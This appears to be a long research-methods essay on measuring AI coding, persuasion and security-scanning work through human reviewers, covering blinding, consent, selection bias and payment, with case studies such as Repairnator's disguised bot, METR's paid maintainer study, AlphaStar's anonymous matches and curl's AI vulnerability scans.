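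Singh, Sovrano and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Each of 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision labeled as either human or AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but more complex code made participants more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

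The experiment is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. If the participants were split evenly between the labels and accepted about half the revisions, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. It could easily have missed a difference of five or ten points, which would still matter to an evaluator comparing two agents.

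A label can also change how people work without changing their final decision. In a 2024 laboratory study of 28 people, Tang and others found that participants did more of some kinds of checking, and performed better, when told that a language model had written the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the participants were unreliable at recognising machine-made code without being told. That is encouraging for blinding, although the study used short fragments of code, and a full pull request reveals more about its author.

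Some of the difference in how reviewers treat labelled and unlabelled work may be reasonable. In the study of performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with an agent's track record in the project. A maintainer who trusts a familiar agent more is using relevant information, which hiding the label removes. Evaluators should therefore hide the label to measure the quality of the code, but leave it visible to learn how a project would treat the agent in practice.

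### Was Repairnator's false name necessary?

Repairnator's team invented Luc Esape because they expected maintainers to hold a known bot to a higher standard. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) argues that people are biased against machines and forgive more errors from human peers.

They cited *Among the Machines* (2016), in which Murgia and others built a bot to answer questions about error messages on Stack Overflow. The bot posed as a human in one run and revealed that it was a machine in a second. The two versions worked identically but got "quite different reactions". That was a reason to worry about a label effect, but the study tested answers on a forum, not patches that a project would have to maintain.

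The Repairnator study couldn't show whether the disguise made any difference, because the team never sent comparable patches under the bot's own name. Projects merged five of the 12 patches, or 42%, but with so few patches the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%. After two years of running Repairnator, Monperrus (2019) wrote in *Explainable Software Bot Contributions* that projects often ignore or reject "dry" patches, which don't say what bug they fix or how they change the software, so a better explanation might have helped as much as a human name.

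To avoid wasting developers' "valuable time", a team member checked each patch before sending it. But according to Monperrus and colleagues, the member also checked whether the patch resembled a human fix, which helped to maintain the disguise.

The researchers said very little about the ethics. The 2018 article says in one sentence that they had since disclosed Luc's real identity on each of his pull requests "for sake of ethics". The 2019 version says only that they had disclosed it. Neither mentions an ethics board or discusses whether the developers minded. Both identify the five projects that merged a patch and print most of the developers' replies, so readers can easily find the people who were fooled.

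The false name also caused a practical problem, because it hid who was responsible for the code from a project that wanted to know. The project, Eclipse Ditto, could accept code only from people who had signed the Eclipse Foundation's contributor agreement. Monperrus and colleagues were "puzzled", because a bot can't sign an agreement, and asked who owns a bot's work and who is responsible for it. A developer later thanked Luc for going through the Eclipse process, so presumably somebody completed it.

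An evaluator can keep reviewers blind without inventing a person, by sending human and AI patches from the same account. The account would be openly labelled as belonging to a study, and a named organisation would answer questions about all the patches. Maintainers would know who was responsible, but not which patches came from a machine.

### Do people review differently when they know about a test?

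Reviewers who know that a study is running may read more carefully, or they may start to distrust everything. These have different effects on the results, which the earlier formula for acceptance rates helps to show. Suppose that 70% of the human patches in a study are good, compared with 50% of the AI patches, and that reviewers don't know which are which. The numbers are again invented:

| Reviewers' state of mind | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Human acceptance rate | AI acceptance rate | Difference |
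|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 20% | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| More careful | 80% | 10% | 59% | 45% | 14 points |
| More suspicious | 50% | 5% | 36.5% | 27.5% | 9 points |

An evaluator who sent only AI patches would see the acceptance rate change from 40% to 45% or 27.5%, even though the patches' quality hadn't changed. Including human patches makes the comparison more reliable. The reviewers' mood affects both kinds of patch, so the human patches have the higher acceptance rate in all three cases.

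Extra care can improve the measurement. The careful reviewers in the table are better at telling good patches from bad ones, so the evaluator needs fewer submissions to detect a difference in quality. Consent spoils the result only if the evaluator wants to know how careful people are on an ordinary day. The kernel study examined that, but most tests of coding agents don't.

Evaluators can also check whether reviewers have changed their behaviour by comparing it with the project's public records from before the study, including how often reviewers merged patches, how long reviews took and how much reviewers commented. If reviewers spend twice as long on everybody's patches once the study starts, it has probably affected them. If nothing changes, the evaluator can be somewhat more confident that the results reflect normal practice, though other events can also change a project's workload.

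### What if most maintainers refuse?

Reviewers who agree to a test probably differ from those who refuse. They may like AI more, have more spare time or be more confident in their reviewing. This difference can bias the results more than the effect of being watched, because the evaluator has no review decisions from those who refused.

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 maintainers to review one patch each. Forty agree, and they accept 20 of the 40 patches. Without further assumptions, the evaluator knows only that the acceptance rate for all 100 would be between 20%, if the other 60 would all have rejected their patches, and 80%, if they would all have accepted them.

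In general, if a share c of maintainers agree to take part and accept a share a of the patches, the rate for everyone lies between:

c·a and c·a + (1 − c)

The width of this range is 1 − c, which is simply the share of people who refused. Sending the 40 volunteers more patches would give a better estimate of what they do, but it would not narrow the range for everyone else. Persuading more people to take part would:

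| Maintainers who agree | Possible rate for all 100, if volunteers accept half |
|---|---|
| 40 | 20–80% |
| 60 | 30–70% |
| 80 | 40–60% |
| 95 | 47.5–52.5% |

These are worst-case ranges, and a modest assumption can narrow them. If those who refused would have accepted the patches no more often than the volunteers did, the range in the first row shrinks to 20–50%. If their acceptance rate would instead have been within 20 points of the volunteers' rate, the range becomes 38–62%.

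The evaluator can also use projects' past behaviour to adjust for who volunteered. Suppose 30 of the 40 volunteers come from projects that have usually merged AI work and accept 60% of the patches, while the other ten come from warier projects and accept 20%, giving the overall rate of 50%. If 40 of the original 100 maintainers belong to AI-friendly projects and 60 to wary ones, applying the same rates to all 100 gives 36%. The adjustment assumes that people who refused would have acted like volunteers from similar projects, which may be wrong, but it is better than treating the volunteers as typical.

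A covert test avoids refusals but often has a similar problem, because many people never answer. When Wiratsin and colleagues wrote up their tests of improved Java code, projects had accepted 12 of their 57 pull requests and left 40 undecided. Depending on how many of those 40 were later accepted, the final acceptance rate could be anywhere from 21% to 91%, a wider range than in the example with 60 refusals.

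That study disclosed the test, but keeping it secret wouldn't have made busy maintainers reply. Their silence is a result if an evaluator is measuring how often strangers respond, but if the evaluator is measuring whether the code is good, maintainers who don't reply are missing data, just like those who refuse.

Selection bias from relying on volunteers does less damage when the evaluator wants to compare two agents. If the evaluator randomly assigns each volunteer a patch from one of the agents, the comparison is fair among the volunteers, even though other maintainers might have preferred the agent that the volunteers rated lower.

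### How to combine consent with blinding

One remedy is to ask for general consent months ahead. A maintainer might agree in January to receive up to five disguised patches before July. If she reviews 200 patches in that time, at most 2.5% will belong to the test, and she can hardly stay on alert for all 200. The long gap helps the measurement but weakens the consent, because people forget what they agreed to and new reviewers join. The evaluator should remind participants occasionally, without saying when the next patch is due, and ask newcomers separately.

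Mixing in human-written items stops reviewers from assuming that everything in the study came from a machine, and it provides the comparison in the table above. The human-written patches should be work that the project needs anyway. Otherwise, the evaluator doubles the reviewers' workload just to get better statistics. The people who wrote those patches also need to agree, since the study compares their work with a machine's.

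Human and AI patches must also look alike. METR hid who had written the patches when it paid maintainers to review them. In a live project, the account, the style of the description and the speed of the replies can all reveal a bot, so the evaluator has to disguise those too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that one pull request may combine human code, generated tests and later human repairs, so someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as AI-made.

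At the end of the test, the evaluator can ask reviewers to guess which items were AI-made. If they do no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they guess most of them correctly, the label effect may be present even though nobody saw a label.

Sometimes a study has to deceive participants as well as withhold information from them. People can consent to be deceived within limits. A project might allow a false name on a working patch but forbid planted security holes, invented personal tragedies and anything that takes more than an hour to review. Participants would know that some of what they were told could be false, though not which part. The limits need to be specific so that participants aren't agreeing to whatever deception the researchers later find useful.

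Debriefing then gives participants the facts that the evaluator withheld. It should come before the project releases any code from the test, so that maintainers can recheck what they merged. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data, even after they learn how they did.

Withdrawals make the estimate less precise, though by much less than the refusals already do. If two maintainers who accepted their patch and two who rejected it withdrew from the group of 40, half of the remaining 36 would have accepted, and the range of possible acceptance rates for all 100 would widen from 20–80% to 18–82%. Maintainers who accepted may also be more likely to withdraw, because someone who approved an embarrassing mistake has more reason to do so. The evaluator can report how many people withdrew and count them with the refusals.

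### AlphaStar's anonymous matches

In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined individual consent with blinding when it tested AlphaStar, a system that plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced in July that experimental versions of AlphaStar would play a small number of matches on the European competitive ladder, which pairs players of similar skill. Players could opt in through a window in the game and change their minds at any time through the menu.

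AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so players who had opted in didn't know whether a particular opponent was human. Blizzard said DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to face players' usual mix of strategies. A player who knew the opponent was a machine might have spent the match looking for an odd tactic to confuse it.

Of the four facts, players knew three: that a study was running, that some opponents would be AI and that DeepMind was measuring how well its system played. They didn't know which matches were part of the test. Blizzard had given permission for the venue, and each player had decided individually whether to take part. The matches counted towards players' ratings as usual, so they had a reason to try their best against any opponent.

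That October, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals and colleagues, reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league. Its rating was above those of 99.8% of ranked players. The paper also reported that a majority of players had opted in.

Refusals were also less of a problem than they would be in a code review. Each opponent already had a rating, mostly earned against other players whether or not they had joined the study, so DeepMind knew how strong its volunteers were. Code projects have no equivalent rating, although their past treatment of AI work can serve as a rough substitute. The volunteers might still have differed from those who refused in other ways, such as being more curious about AI.

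The disguise was imperfect, since players shared recordings of opponents whose style of play made them suspect AlphaStar. Asking participants after each match whether they thought they had faced a machine would have shown how often they guessed correctly, and whether those who guessed correctly played differently.

The players' consent was also unusually easy to get, because anyone looking for a match was going to spend that time playing somebody anyway, and losing to AlphaStar was no worse than losing to a person. A maintainer who agrees to review five extra patches gives up time that would have gone to something else, and may have to look after whatever gets merged. Evaluators can offer a similar opt-in, but should expect fewer people to accept.

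## What can paid reviewers who agreed to take part measure, and what should they be paid?

Paying maintainers can persuade more of them to take part in a test. In March 2026, METR published a study in which it hired maintainers to review AI-written patches outside their live projects. Of the published studies done with maintainers' consent, it probably comes closest to reproducing a real merge decision.

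### METR's study of hired maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the patch works. METR asked whether the projects' maintainers would have merged the patches that passed, to find out if the benchmark made agents look more useful than they are.

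The study recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. Together they reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same set of issues. The projects had merged all 47 of these patches at the time.

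Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects that METR had reset to their state before the fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. METR sent the patches in waves so that nobody saw two patches for the same issue in one wave. It found no sign that reviewers became harsher or more lenient over successive waves.

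To save the maintainers' time, METR counted patches that failed the automated grader as rejections without sending them for review. It checked this shortcut on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had failed a valid patch.

### Why 68% counts as full marks

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. On average, they still judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that reviewers disagree mostly about small final changes.

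An agent can hardly do better than the patches that projects really accepted, so METR treated 68% as the ceiling:

adjusted score = agent's acceptance rate ÷ human patches' acceptance rate

An agent whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. METR concluded that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

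The adjustment is sensible but slightly favours the agents. Dividing the acceptance rate by s, the share of good patches that reviewers accept, gives the true share of good patches only if reviewers never accept a bad one. Suppose half of an agent's patches are good, and reviewers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The acceptance rate is 39% and the adjusted score is 57%, seven points above the true share. The check on failed patches suggests that METR's reviewers seldom accepted plainly broken code, but it provides little evidence about subtler faults.

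The ceiling is also uncertain because it was estimated from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the agent with a 34% acceptance rate could have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

With only four reviewers, it is hard to separate a project's standards from one person's taste. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have stricter standards than the others, or METR may have happened to hire a strict reviewer for it. The gap appeared in all three projects, so the finding that the grader is too generous looks solid, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

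The maintainers could only accept a patch or request changes, and METR never gave the agents a chance to make those changes. The Decoder therefore overstated the result when it reported that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged".

### What a private copy loses and what harm it avoids

Projects normally run automated tests on every patch, and reviewers see the results. METR couldn't keep those tests running on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader and asked them to review without the test results. It also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which made the agents' job easier than in a live project.

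The issues were also old, so a maintainer might have recognised a fix that the project merged years ago. OpenAI describes another drawback of old issues in a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks. People wrote the issues for one another, often in the middle of a long exchange, so the description of a problem doesn't always match the code the project eventually merged, though a human contributor could have asked what the maintainer meant.

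A single verdict on a patch that can't be revised also doesn't show how much work remains. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff examined 15 agent patches and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one mergeable, and about 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. A rejected patch can still be useful if fixing it is quicker than writing a new one. An evaluator could measure this by letting the agent answer review comments inside the private copy, although each extra round would take more of the reviewer's time.

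More reviewers, current issues and working tests would fix most of these problems. But reviewers still wouldn't have to maintain what they accept, and the study couldn't show whether a project would want the change at all.

In exchange, the private copy removes nearly all the harm that a live test can do. A bug that reviewers miss can't reach users, and the test patches don't delay reviews for real contributors. Reviewers' embarrassing mistakes also stay off the public record. An evaluator could plant security holes in a private copy, provided the reviewers had agreed to a study that might contain them.

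### Studying persuasion without deceiving a forum

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, describes a persuasion test that used material from r/changemyview without posting anything there. OpenAI collected posts from the forum and persuasive replies that people had written, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders saw a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. After 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply had a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. This was about 80% to 90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

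OpenAI had picked persuasive human replies, so they were a harder standard than the mixture of comments the Zurich team used. But OpenAI's outcome measure was weaker, because a grader can call an argument persuasive without changing their own mind, and the person who held the opinion never saw the AI's reply. The forum's members hadn't agreed to this use of their posts either, but OpenAI didn't lie to them or take up their time.

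Researchers can measure real changes of mind by recruiting people who agree to let someone try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 such people and nearly 19,000 conversations. An Oxford ethics committee approved the work, and every participant gave informed consent. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

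Software randomly chose whether each participant was paired with an AI or a human, whereas the Reddit experiment had no such random assignment. The humans were also trying to win. They included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

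Because the researchers controlled the conversations, they could also test why the AI had an advantage. When they made it write short messages at human speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against it and studying its replies. The advantage seems to come largely from how many factual claims an AI can fit into a conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of their own £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with chatting about a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p.

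Because the participants had consented, it was easy to invite them back. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who returned had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The Reddit experiment couldn't have shown this, because a delta records only that someone reconsidered at the time.

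These experiments can't show how many people on a busy forum would read an AI's argument to the end. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get elsewhere. Consent also didn't protect participants from false information. Some models made far more inaccurate claims than the human persuaders, and participants mostly couldn't tell. A debriefing in such a study should correct the false claims, which takes some effort when every conversation is different.

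### How much have studies paid?

METR hasn't published the hourly rate for its maintainer study, but other studies give a wide range:

| Study | Who did the work | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | $150 |
| METR, from August 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | $50 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People whose opinions were the result | About £12 |
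| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ordinary people acting as persuaders | £12, or £24 for winners of a qualifying tournament |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Elite debaters | £30 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Professional canvassers | £140 |

The two METR rates, which come from studies of whether AI tools speed up developers working on their own projects, are the most relevant to code review. In an update on the second study, METR (2026) concludes that cutting the rate to $50 probably made its volunteers less typical. But the main cause was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which wouldn't deter anyone from reviewing patches. METR is nevertheless considering higher pay.

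### Hourly pay, fees per review and bonuses

The form of payment, as well as the amount, can affect the results. For its first developer study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR considered a bonus for each completed task but decided against it. Developers might have split their work into smaller pieces to collect more bonuses, or lowered their standards to finish sooner.

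A fixed fee per review also rewards skimming. At $100 a patch, a reviewer who takes 84 minutes earns about $71 an hour, while one who skims for 20 minutes earns $300 an hour. An hourly rate removes that reward but lets reviewers take longer than they need. A cap on total hours limits this, and METR planned to fund about 40 hours per developer.

Bonuses for accuracy work best when there is a correct answer. In the same study, METR hired people to label what developers were doing in screen recordings, such as typing or reading, and offered them $250 if their labels came close to its own on the one in ten that it checked. Whether a patch deserves merging is often a matter of judgment. If METR had rewarded its maintainers for matching the projects' original decisions, they would have lost money on about a third of the human patches, perhaps for being honest. Its bonus based on peer ratings avoids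 this, though peers may give higher ratings to reviews they agree with. A bonus for finding real bugs would be easier to verify, but it would push reviewers towards rejecting patches.

The evaluator should never tie pay to the verdict. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their human persuaders a bonus of roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how well they did, but paid the people being persuaded the same hourly rate whatever they concluded. A bounty ties pay to the verdict by paying the sender for a favourable decision, which helped to fill curl's queue with bad reports.

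### Does payment bias the verdict or pressure people?

METR expected hourly pay to have little effect on its developers beyond encouraging them to take part, but it didn't test this. Pay could bias reviewers in either direction. A maintainer who hopes for more work from an AI company might judge its agent leniently, while another might feel that a paid reviewer ought to find something wrong. The urge to find fault could explain why reviewers rejected a third of the human patches, but so could the missing tests and the lack of any conversation with the author.

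Including human patches deals with much of this, but not if reviewers can recognise the sponsor's agent and want to please the sponsor. Hiring reviewers through an independent organisation would reduce that temptation. An evaluator could also measure the effect of pay by giving randomly chosen reviewers more, comparing their verdicts with those of the other reviewers on the same patches, and topping up the others' pay afterwards.

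Ethics boards worry that large payments lead people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Reviewing code in a private copy carries little risk, so $150 an hour is hard to call coercive. The worry would be stronger if the same money persuaded a volunteer to let untested AI patches into a live project, where other people would bear some of the risk. A maintainer who depends on the income may also find it difficult to quit. The evaluator can help by paying for all hours worked, whether the maintainer quits or is dropped. METR did this for three developers whose work it stopped collecting, including one it had dropped for widespread cheating.

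### Should the money go to the person or the project?

A maintainer who reviews patches in a private copy does all the work and should get the wage. Paying only the project would leave a volunteer unpaid, and might make it awkward for them to refuse if the project needed the donation.

But the project can still lose out, because paid reviewing can take up hours that the maintainer would have spent on it. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, written by a volunteer who maintains several projects, describes careful, tested pull requests that he hasn't had time to review. If an evaluator buys ten hours that he would have spent on them, he gets paid and the contributors wait longer. The evaluator could avoid this by also funding ten hours of work on the real queue, which would double the wage bill.

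The case for paying both the reviewer and the project is stronger in a live project, because several people may discuss a patch and someone else may have to maintain it. A maintainer already paid by an employer to review might not be allowed to take a second wage, but could direct the money to the project instead. The project's members should know about any payment. Otherwise they would be trusting a colleague's merge decisions without knowing that an AI company was paying for them.

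### What would 300 reviews cost?

The hourly rate is easier to find than the time a review takes. METR asked its maintainers to record their review times, but its write-up gives no average. SoftwareSeni's *Why AI Pull Requests Cost More Than They Contribute to Open-Source Projects* repeats a widely circulated figure of 84 minutes per AI pull request. This is a company blog and the figure's origin is unclear, so the table also shows the half hour and three hours that Stenberg gave as the range for one person checking a security report:

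| Time per review | Total for 300 reviews | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 150 hours | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| 84 minutes | 420 hours | $21,000 | $63,000 |
| 3 hours | 900 hours | $45,000 | $135,000 |

The first row may be the most realistic for a study like METR's, because the human patches in its sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Agents now attempt much larger changes, and 84 minutes could be too little for those.

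If ten reviewers each spent five hours on training and interviews and earned a $250 bonus, the middle cost estimate at the higher rate would rise from $63,000 to $73,000. With 300 reviews split evenly between two agents, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in their acceptance rates.

An evaluator who sent the same patches to volunteers without asking would pay nothing, but the volunteers would still spend 420 hours reviewing them. One volunteer with three hours a week for a project would need 140 weeks to do it all. Split among 300 such volunteers, the work would take nearly half of each person's project time for one week.

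The unpaid test would also need many more patches, because strangers often don't reply. In Wiratsin and colleagues' study of improved Java code, projects had decided on 17 of 57 pull requests when the team wrote up its results. At that rate, an evaluator would have to send about 1,000 pull requests to get 300 decisions, and people would still have to open or at least notice many of the other 700. A live project does get to keep any good patches, whereas fixes for old issues in a private copy are no use to anyone, so the reviewers in METR's design receive only their wage.

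Evaluators can get more from the hours they pay maintainers for by asking maintainers to write down their standards. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, for which more than 20 contributors from 36 projects turned their reviewing judgement into grading criteria. Cognition says each task took over 40 hours, or about 29 reviews of 84 minutes, so a task starts to save maintainers' time once an evaluator has used it to grade more than 29 patches. The criteria can misjudge a patch that nobody anticipated, so a maintainer should still check a sample of the results.

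These sums are small for a large AI company but not for a doctoral student. At $150 an hour, a student with $5,000 could pay for about 24 reviews of 84 minutes each. An acceptance rate based on 24 patches has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way. The student would learn more from the public record of past merges, or from joining a larger team's study.

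## Which communities and contests have agreed to judge AI work, and on what terms?

An evaluator who can't afford to hire reviewers can look for an opt-in partner venue, one that has agreed in advance to judge AI work on stated terms. A few code projects, conferences and contests have done this. The most important differences in their terms are who agreed, what the individual judges knew, how the parties limited the volume of AI work, who paid, and who controlled publication.

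### Three AI scans of curl

In 2026, while strangers were sending curl more security reports than it could comfortably handle, it also received the results of three larger AI-assisted searches of its code. These searches were mainly meant to find flaws, but they also tested the AI, because curl's team had to decide which findings were real.

The first came out of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model for defence. Open-source projects could apply through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation security project. Its representatives contacted Daniel Stenberg, who accepted and signed a contract, as he recounts in *curl up 2026 summary*. Weeks later, he still had no access. Somebody who already had the model then offered him a scan, and he accepted. He has chosen not to name that person.

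The scan's report, which arrived on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team accepted only one. Three of the rejected findings described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, almost none of which were false alarms.

A month later, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl's code. In *Daniel's week* of 12 June, Stenberg (2026) described this as "some kind of cooperation" with OpenAI and presumed that the engineer had used its models. By then, curl had confirmed that one of the 22 issues on the engineer's list was a vulnerability. Stenberg didn't say whether curl had agreed to the work beforehand, so it may not be an example of consent.

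The third scan was clearly voluntary. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on 8 October. Over six months, the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. OSS Scanner sends its findings straight to maintainers who are willing to check them. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, enrolled the project at the end of October, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities.

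In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the curl team agreed with five of the findings, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and judged three not to be bugs. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

| Scan | Did curl agree beforehand? | Claimed vulnerabilities or issues | Vulnerabilities curl confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
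| Mythos, May | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | Unknown | 22 | 1 at the time of writing |
| OSS Scanner, November | Yes | 45 | 5 |

Mythos looks several times more accurate than the Trail of Bits engineer in these counts because the engineer's 22 issues included ordinary bugs, while the other two reports listed ordinary bugs separately. With those bugs included for all three, curl confirmed one vulnerability among about 25 findings from Mythos, one among 22 from Trail of Bits, and five among 68 from OSS Scanner, which are rates of about 4% to 7%.

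### What did curl's agreement change?

Agreement didn't make the claims of vulnerabilities more accurate. curl confirmed 11% of OSS Scanner's 45 claims as vulnerabilities, which Stenberg says is below the 2026 average for reports to curl, though the project had become stricter about what counts as one. The findings were still unusually useful, because 41 of the 45 (91%) identified a real problem of some kind, compared with an estimated 58% of other reports that year. That estimate adds the roughly 43% that turned out to be ordinary bugs to the 15% that would be vulnerabilities if the spring rate held.

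By the earlier cost formula, if 3.5 reviewers each spend an hour on a finding, checking all 45 would take about 158 hours and cost $15,750 at $100 an hour. Five vulnerabilities at $1,100 each bring in $5,500, so the scan breaks even if each of the 36 ordinary bugs is worth about $285 to the project. They may not be worth that much, since Stenberg calls many of them theoretical problems that no user has ever run into. But because the scan is opt-in, curl can judge that for itself and leave if the bugs aren't worth the cost. Stenberg has written that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

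Agreement also did little to control the volume. curl received 45 reports in a single email, more than six weeks' worth at its June rate. Stenberg filed them one by one over several days to soften the effect on his colleagues. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large volumes. Agreeing on a pace would have helped here, although Anthropic may have taken enrolment as permission to send everything. Enrolled projects can pause the reports, but they don't know how many to expect until the first batch arrives.

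curl did control publication. The team put the OSS Scanner reports on its public issue tracker, partly so that outsiders could help assess them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that unchecked findings have no fixed publication deadline, but that a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later validates one. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's general policy shortens the target to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. This could put maintainers under considerable pressure. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629, according to Anthropic (2026).

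### Peer review with and without the organisers

When Sakana AI submitted papers to an ICLR workshop in 2025, it settled more of the terms beforehand than Anthropic did with curl. It chose to send only three papers after talking to the organisers about reviewers' workload. If each paper had three reviewers, as the accepted one did, the nine reviews would have taken 18 to 36 hours in total, at two to four hours each. The company mentions no payment to the reviewers. Their comments also couldn't help an author improve, because all the papers were to be withdrawn.

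All sides had agreed to keep the papers off the conference's public review site, but Sakana AI was free to announce the scores and did. It also disclosed that the other two papers had scored below the acceptance threshold, that its staff had picked the three best papers from a larger set, and that the organisers might still have rejected the one that passed at a final stage. These details make its claim look much less impressive. The company puts acceptance rates at such workshops at 60–70%. If each of three papers had that chance independently, at least one would be accepted 94–97% of the time.

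Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that even a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. The workshop organisers' consent made the test fairer to them, but the workshop's high acceptance rate limited what the test could measure.

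Intology and Autoscience didn't tell the conference's leaders about their submissions, so the organisers had no chance to cap the number of papers. The results may have been as informative as Sakana AI's, but to get them the two companies decided for everyone else that the reviewing was worth doing.

A test that submits fully AI-written papers to ICLR's main conference now needs an explicit exception. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow papers written purely by AI and that authors who use AI must state how. He admitted that conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI writing, so the rule depends mostly on authors' willingness to follow it.

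### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let outside developers use AI programs to propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-written, and only people can rate them.

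X agreed on its raters' behalf to have them judge AI-written notes, and doesn't seem to have asked them individually. But the raters had signed up to judge notes from strangers, and anyone who dislikes AI can skip a note labelled as AI-written, a choice the members of r/changemyview didn't have.

The limits on volume are the most useful part of the arrangement for other venues to copy. At the start, AI writers could propose notes only on posts for which users had requested one. Each AI writer must earn the right to contribute, and gains or loses privileges depending on how helpful people find its notes. A bad writer can no longer take up raters' time, whereas someone banned from sending bug reports to curl could open a new account.

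The ratings are a poor test of accuracy because they measure whether a note seems helpful to people with different views. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work at X, warn that polished but misleading notes might be rated helpful, and that too many AI notes could overwhelm the raters. The label may also affect the ratings. But X lets anyone download the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check a developer's claims without asking volunteers to rate more notes.

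### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who attempt six problems over two days. In July 2025, the organisers worked with several AI companies that wanted to try the same problems. Google DeepMind submitted solutions by a version of its Gemini model, and the IMO's coordinators, who also mark the students' work, gave them 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score.

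OpenAI claimed the same score but had not joined this arrangement. It used the problems once they were public and had three former IMO medallists grade its model's proofs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to enter a version that required solutions in a formal, machine-checkable language. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary English, and that nobody had offered it a version that accepted them.

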